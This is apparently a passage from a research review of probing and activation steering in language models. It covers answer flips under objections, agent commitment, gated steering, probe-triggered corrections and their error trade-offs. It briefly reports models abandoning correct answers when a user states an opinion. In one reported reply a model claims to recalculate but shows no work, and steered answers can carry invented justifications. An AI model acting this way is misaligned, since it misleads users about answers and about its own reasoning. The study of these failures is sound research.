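| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

When ten models were ranked by how often objections flipped their answers, the ranking for objections that state an opinion was almost unrelated to the ranking for those that only dispute the answer. A single flip rate therefore can't measure how stable a model's answers are in general. Among the strongest models, Claude Opus 5 showed almost no effect from a stated opinion, and GPT-6 Astra changed its usual answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays.

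Huang and Zhang also asked each model about every story 21 times in advance to see how consistent its answers were. Claude Sonnet 5 was closely divided on ten stories, and on those the one-sentence opinion had an effect of 92 percentage points. On stories where all 21 answers agreed, an observer could have predicted the answer with near certainty from the story alone, but the opinion still had an effect of 17.5 points.

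Whether such a change improves the answer depends on how the model responds. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually recomputed the answer after an objection, and 85% to 94% of the replies that showed new working were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work and, when the user stated an opinion, abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. In one reply, it wrote that it would recalculate more carefully, but it showed no calculation and gave a new wrong answer.

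Text can also make an answer harder to change. When Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a complete, correct derivation as its earlier answer, objections raised the flip rate by only 4 to 6 points. When the earlier answer contained only the final number and verdict, objections raised the rate by 17 to 32 points. But a derivation containing an error also made the model less likely to abandon a wrong result when the user disputed it. Something similar may happen when a model has already written a long justification for a mistaken early decision.

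### Premature commitment in agents

A wrong early choice can do more harm in an agent, because it affects every later search and tool call. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, call commitment premature when settling early prevents a useful revision. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to look up information, and measured how similar its activations were at the fourth step across the ten runs of each question. They call this similarity "representational commitment", which differs from commitment within a single response.

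Questions with more similar activations tended to have less variation in the number of steps per run (a correlation of −0.35). The link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how similar the retrieved text was, so runs may often have looked alike because the agent had read the same documents. Similarity also didn't indicate whether the answer was correct, since it was about as high on questions the agent consistently got wrong as on those it got right.

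They then compared two prompts, both added at the third step. One told the agent to commit to a strategy and not start over, and the other was a neutral passage of about the same length. The number of steps varied 28% less with the commitment prompt than with the neutral one. It varied 15% less than with no added prompt, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy did not improve, and the four questions that the agent had consistently answered wrongly stayed wrong. Correcting premature commitment would require a prompt with the opposite effect, since this one makes an agent stick to its strategy.

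Mehta and Datta also tried steering the model toward more consistent behavior, but only on five questions. Variation fell on two and stayed the same or rose slightly on the other three, and steering sometimes disrupted the reasoning. The prompts were tested on 100 questions and took effect one step earlier, so these results can't show whether prompting or steering works better. Neither experiment measured how often the final answer flipped.

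The agent received the commitment prompt regardless of what its activations showed. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) instead uses activations to decide whether to intervene. While a model is reasoning, it drafts several questions for a teacher model, and a probe estimates from the activations how likely the model would be to reach the correct answer after each one. The model asks for help only if at least one estimate is low enough. The only other method described here that uses a probe's reading to decide what text to add is Future Probe Controlled Generation, which selects among candidates at every sentence, even when the model is already heading for the desired outcome.

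## Can detection and correction run together as a dependable procedure?

Developers could combine detection with correction by steering a model only when a probe predicts a problem. In the closest experiments so far, targeted changes repaired up to about half of the failures, but the researchers had mostly chosen those failures after seeing the outputs. When they used a probe to choose the cases, the gains were smaller and varied between models.

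### From reading to checking

The procedure starts by reading a probe, often at the last token of the prompt. If the reading passes a threshold, the software sets the steering strength for that request, for example with the minimal-step rule, which computes the strength from the probe's logit. The software then adds the steering vector while the model writes, and checks the response before anyone relies on it.

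Detection and steering generally work best with different directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions, from one that allows for how much activations vary within each class to the plain mean difference. They set the steering strengths so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection were.

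*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a version with explicit checks. A classifier first determines whether a request is about shutting the model down. If steering is warranted, the system tries up to five strengths and keeps the smallest one that changes the response enough and meets a condition on its probability mass. Checks like these can confirm that steering had an effect, but they can't show that the new answer is better. Reading the same probe again would be even less informative, because steering along the probe's weights automatically changes its reading.

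### What a gate prevents

A gate is a rule that decides whether to steer a given request, or how strongly. Without one, the push also affects requests that the model was handling well. Lee and colleagues introduced an early version in 2024, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST). As *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) explains, CAST uses one vector c for the kind of context that calls for steering and another vector v for the desired behavior:

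h' = h + αv if the cosine similarity of h and c exceeds a threshold; otherwise h' = h

For example, c could represent harmful requests and v could represent refusal, so the method would leave ordinary requests unchanged. Later methods made the gate more gradual. *GAPS* (2026) describes one that scales the push by a probe's output, and introduces another that gates each entry of the activation separately at each step.

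An unrelated prompt can still happen to score highly along a single direction. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, therefore check whether a prompt resembles the examples used to build the steering. They compute how well those examples support the prompt's activation, and compare the result with a reference set of ordinary prompts for the task. If r is the share of reference prompts with better support, the gate multiplies the steering strength by

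g = min{1, (1 − r)/(1 − p)}

With p = 0.9, a prompt with better support than at least a tenth of the reference set gets the full push. At r = 0.95 the push is half as strong, and at r = 1 there is none. The method computes the scaling factor g at the last prompt token and uses it for the whole response. A second factor weakens the push when an activation already points in the desired direction.

The gate slightly weakens the push even on the intended task. Since r is spread evenly for ordinary prompts, a tenth of them fall above 0.9, and these get half the normal push on average.

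Dalili and colleagues also tested a simpler gate, based on distances to the nearest training examples, with four steering methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They had built the steering on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Several of the methods substantially reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions and school-level math when used without a gate. Adding the gate kept accuracy close to that of the unsteered model, but it lowered the combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA by 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points.

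CAST and the support gate both identify the kind of request. They can avoid applying a truthfulness vector to a math problem, but among the questions the vector was built for, they do not identify the ones the model is about to get wrong.

### An invented example of the trade-off

Suppose a model gets 1,000 yes/no requests and would answer 100 of them wrong. A probe trained to predict errors catches 90 of these and raises 45 false alarms among the other 900 requests. Steering then flips 60% of the flagged answers, right and wrong alike. These numbers are invented, and most published flip rates are lower.

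Steering corrects 54 of the 90 detected errors and spoils 27 of the 45 correct answers that the probe wrongly flagged. This leaves 46 of the original 100 errors, including 10 that the probe missed and 36 that steering failed to flip. The 27 new errors bring the total to 73. Without the probe, steering all 1,000 requests would correct 60 answers and spoil 540.

The next table keeps the probe and the flip rate the same but makes errors rarer. The figures are averages, so some are fractions.

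| Wrong before, per 1,000 | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54 | 27 | 73 |
| 50 | 27 | 28.5 | 51.5 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 34.3 |

When only 10 answers would have been wrong, the procedure more than triples the number of errors. The probe is as accurate as before, but it now examines 990 correct answers and raises a false alarm on 5% of them. More generally, let e be the share of answers that would be wrong. Steering helps if

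e × (share of errors caught) × (flip rate for wrong answers) > (1 − e) × (false alarm rate) × (flip rate for right answers)

If the two flip rates are equal, they cancel out, and the break-even error rate in the example is about 5.3%. A stronger push would increase the gains above that rate and the losses below it, but would not change the rate itself.

A stricter threshold can help. Suppose it catches only 60% of the errors but lowers the false alarm rate to 1%. With 50 errors per 1,000 answers, steering then corrects 18 and spoils about 6. With 10 errors per 1,000, it still spoils more answers than it corrects.

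For yes/no questions, a simpler alternative is to reverse every answer that the probe flags. In the original example, this would correct 90 answers and spoil 45, leaving 55 wrong, fewer than with steering. Steering is more useful when there are several possible answers, or when the rest of the response has to fit the new answer. But the text it produces may contain an invented justification, as the experiments on flipped answers showed.

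### Which answer is coming, and whether it is wrong

The probe in the example predicts errors, but most probes in this field predict which answer or action is coming. Such a probe can give a reading of 95% for "yes" whether "yes" is right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues' δ settled on wrong answers as well as right ones, so steering against every settled answer would mostly spoil correct ones.

A probe that detects a cause of wrong answers may still fail to predict which answers will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 to the result. In all five setups, which used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a linear probe distinguished altered from unaltered contexts with an AUROC above 0.98. But it was close to chance at predicting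 which altered problems would end in a wrong answer. The probe detected the error whether the model carried it forward or recovered from it.

Probes trained directly on correctness do better. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses one to decide which answers to accept, without steering the model. When the system accepted the highest-scoring 70% of 614 answers, 92.6% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 88.4% when it ranked answers only by surface features. That probe read the reasoning up to the line that gives the final answer. A second version, which predicted correctness without seeing the answer, did not measurably improve a baseline that also checked whether several sampled answers agreed. However, it predicts earlier, which is an advantage for intervening before the model finishes.

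### When a probe chooses the cases

Goel and colleagues tested three corrections that ran whenever their probe detected an altered context, at most three times per problem. The first added an instruction to recheck the work, the second had the model rewrite the previous step, and the third sampled several versions of the current step and kept the one whose activation looked least like an error. The third resembles Future Probe Controlled Generation, which uses a probe to choose among candidate sentences.

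The recheck instruction and the rewritten step made correct answers wrong at about the same rate as they corrected wrong ones. Choosing among samples corrected more answers than it made wrong across the models. On Llama-3.1-8B it corrected four and made none wrong, but four is a small number, and the results also depended on the type of error.

The balance was poor partly because the probe detected altered contexts whether or not the model was going to recover, so it also triggered corrections on problems the model would have answered correctly. The threshold could cause further trouble outside the experiment. Goel and colleagues chose the one that maximizes the share of altered contexts caught minus the false alarm rate. This gives the two rates equal weight, which is right only if about half of all cases need correcting and a false alarm does as much harm as a successful correction does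 good.

A false alarm does less harm if steering makes the model decline to answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters this way on PopQA, a set of factual questions. They classified errors by asking each question again five times. They called an error uncertain if the wrong answer came back at most twice, and confident if it came back at least four times, with no correct answer in any attempt.

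Steering toward "unknown" raised the share of "I don't know" responses by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors, but only by 2 to 5 points on confident ones. It rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, even when the model had given the right answer in another attempt. This kind of steering therefore helps least with confident errors, which most need correction because users are least likely to notice them.

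They then steered the models only on questions that a probe had flagged. They had decided in advance that this gate should keep at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors and at least halve the unnecessary refusals to answer. The gate protected correct answers, but only one of the three models, Qwen3.5-9B, met both criteria.

A probe can also be redundant if the prompt already tells the model when to decline. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) introduced a method that uses a probe during reasoning to detect unanswerable questions. When the probe's output exceeds a threshold, the software ends the reasoning and adds an instruction not to answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of this method on 1,000 samples, using a model already instructed to stop when information was missing. The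 model correctly decided whether to decline in 79.4% of cases without the probe and 79.2% with it. Further training raised this to 83.4%.

### Getting a model to disclose a conflict

Another approach is to try an instruction first and steer only where it fails. Assefa and Cho did this in their experiment with pairs of conflicting documents. Besides changing which document Qwen3.5-0.8B followed, they tried to make it tell the user that the documents disagreed. It did so in about 11% of answers without being asked, and in 529 of 1,500 answers (35.3%) when the prompt asked it to point out any conflict. In 22.4% it also declined to choose a side.

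The steering test started with 141 answers that still gave one side without mentioning the conflict and had not been used to build the steering directions. It kept the 109 cases where the model could not give either document's answer from memory. The test then steered the model at layer 17, at the last prompt token and the first 12 tokens of the response. The steering direction was the mean difference in activations between answers that disclosed the conflict and answers that did not.

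| Steering on the 109 failures | Mentioned the conflict |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One direction, strength 6 | 20 |
| One direction, strength 8 | 29 |
| Two directions, strengths 10 and 12 | 46 |

The second direction, at layer 23, was meant to stop the model from falling back on one document. With both directions, 27 of the 46 answers left the conflict unresolved, while the other 19 mentioned it but leaned to one side. The model still gave a plain one-sided answer in 56 cases. The two-direction test also used higher strengths, so the second direction may not account for the whole improvement.

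Prompting and steering seem to complement each other here. The two directions produced disclosures in 58 of the 141 failures (41%). If that rate held for all 707 one-sided answers in the full set, the combined disclosure rate would rise from 35% to about 55%.

To get that result in practice, the software would have to find the one-sided answers. Assefa and Cho used another language model to read the finished responses, then reran the failures with steering. Their direction could in principle provide an earlier warning, but it predicted disclosure with an AUROC of only 0.77. If the readings for each class followed bell curves with the same spread, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would catch only about 27% of the silent answers. They steered only failures, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same steering would make the model report a conflict between documents that agree.

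### Repairing failures caused by rewording

Rewording a question without changing its meaning can turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse such failures in Qwen3-32B, a larger model than most in this field, on multiple-choice questions from ReClor, a benchmark of logical reading comprehension. They computed a separate correction for each reworded question by taking the difference between one attention layer's outputs for the original and new wordings at the last token of the prompt. They then added this difference while the model processed the reworded question.

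They arrived at this edit in two stages. They first chose a layer by its average effect on all reworded questions, but the test on held-out questions showed no clear benefit. They then reexamined the earlier data and found that layer 54's attention had a much larger effect on failures than on other cases. They committed to that choice before collecting new rewordings of 250 previously unused questions.

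The model answered 220 of the 250 original questions correctly. Those 220 questions had 621 usable rewordings, and the model answered 27 of the rewordings incorrectly. The edit corrected 13 of these 27 failures. As a control, the researchers applied four random edits of the same size to each failure, and none of the 108 attempts corrected the answer. This is strong evidence that the edit's direction mattered, although 27 failures are too few to estimate the repair rate precisely.

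The edit again had no clear average benefit across all reworded questions. In the earlier data, it helped when the new wording had lowered the model's confidence in the right answer and hurt when the wording had raised it. An edit that undoes the effect of rewording also undoes any improvement the rewording made, so it has to be limited to questions the model is about to get wrong.

Hu and colleagues also built a score that predicts failures from the correct option's lead on the original question and two measures of how far the activations for the two wordings differ. For this model, the score had an AUROC of 0.953 on the benchmark used to develop the score and 0.926 on an earlier set of ReClor questions. On the ReClor set, it predicted an average failure rate of 10%, but the actual rate was 2.5%. Software that intervened whenever the predicted risk exceeded a fixed level would therefore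 have intervened too often.

Both the score and the edit require the original question, and the score also requires its correct answer. A user who has the original question could ask it instead of the reworded one. The experiment therefore shows that a targeted correction exists, but not that software could find it from the reworded question alone.

A follow-up test showed that the correction is largely specific to each question. The researchers rearranged the answer options and compared each question's own correction with corrections from other questions that had the same correct letter. The question's own correction repaired 16 of 37 failures, while corrections from other questions worked in 10 of 148 attempts. Of the 32 rewordings that failed in at least one of four arrangements, 28 failed in only one. Taking the majority answer across all four arrangements would therefore probably have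 fixed most of them without access to activations, but it would have used four times the compute.

### Detecting a decision while the model writes

If the reading at the end of the prompt is too uncertain, the software can wait until the model has written more. But it is hard to recognize the right moment without knowing what the model will write next. Zhang and colleagues used a simple rule that stopped once δ was large and its recent signs agreed, and it did no better than chance on the three parity tasks.

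The figures suggest that the rule failed on the original task because it stopped too early. The verdict came after 43.1 tokens on average, and the rule stopped 42.9 tokens before it, so it nearly always stopped at the first token. The rule compared up to three recent signs but accepted fewer when fewer were available, so at the first token it had nothing to compare. On the comparison task it also stopped within about one token, but it was reliable there because the early reading was usually right.

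The tuned rules were more accurate partly because they could not stop before a set fraction of the template. They stopped an average of 6 to 7 tokens before the verdict on the parity tasks and 18 tokens before it on the comparison task. Software could not apply such a rule directly to ordinary responses, because they have no fixed length. The researchers tested each rule on only 19 to 29 responses, too few to exclude an error rate of several percent.

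Waiting longer to detect the model's decision makes detection more reliable but leaves fewer tokens to steer. Steering late may require a stronger intervention, and by then the model may have written reasoning that supports its original answer. Restarting the response from an earlier point would avoid this, but the model would have to write part of it twice.

### Side effects and computing cost

A gate reduces the number of requests exposed to steering's side effects, but does not remove those effects from the requests that are steered. Dalili and colleagues' method raised the share of truthful answers from Mistral-7B from 42% to 85%, but lowered the share of informative answers from 95% to 80%. A model can become more truthful partly by saying less. On another task, plain mean-difference steering cut the toxicity score of Falcon-7B's text from 0.26 to 0.08 but raised perplexity fivefold.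 Dalili and colleagues' method lowered toxicity only to 0.14 but left perplexity unchanged.

Even very weak steering can change a model's wording as well as its decision. When Assefa and Cho weakly steered Gemma 3 1B's choice of document, the wording changed in 83 of 960 runs, about three times as often as the choice did. Random steering of the same strength changed the wording in 39 runs. An evaluation that counts only changes in the choice would miss most of these differences.

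In their comparison, Sadeghi and Becker measured disturbance as the average KL divergence on neutral sentences. They caution that equal disturbance on neutral text does not guarantee equal disturbance on the task, so a developer would still need to test the abilities that matter for the intended use.

Reading and steering usually add little computation. For an activation with 4,096 entries, a linear probe takes about 4,000 multiplications, whereas producing one token with an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 billion. Gao and colleagues describe the overhead of adding a fixed vector as negligible. Methods that compute a new direction for each activation require more computation. Dalili and colleagues' method increased the time to generate text by 32%. Using a quarter of the examples and fewer steps reduced the increase to 7% but lowered the truthfulness score by 1.8 points.

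Checking and repeating responses can take much more computation than steering. In the invented example, the probe flags 135 of 1,000 requests. Steering each of them once from the start adds no extra responses, but trying five strengths and generating a full response for each would add 540, or 54% more text. If there were only 10 errors per 1,000 requests, most of that extra text would be generated for false alarms, because about 50 of the 59 flagged answers would have been right without intervention.
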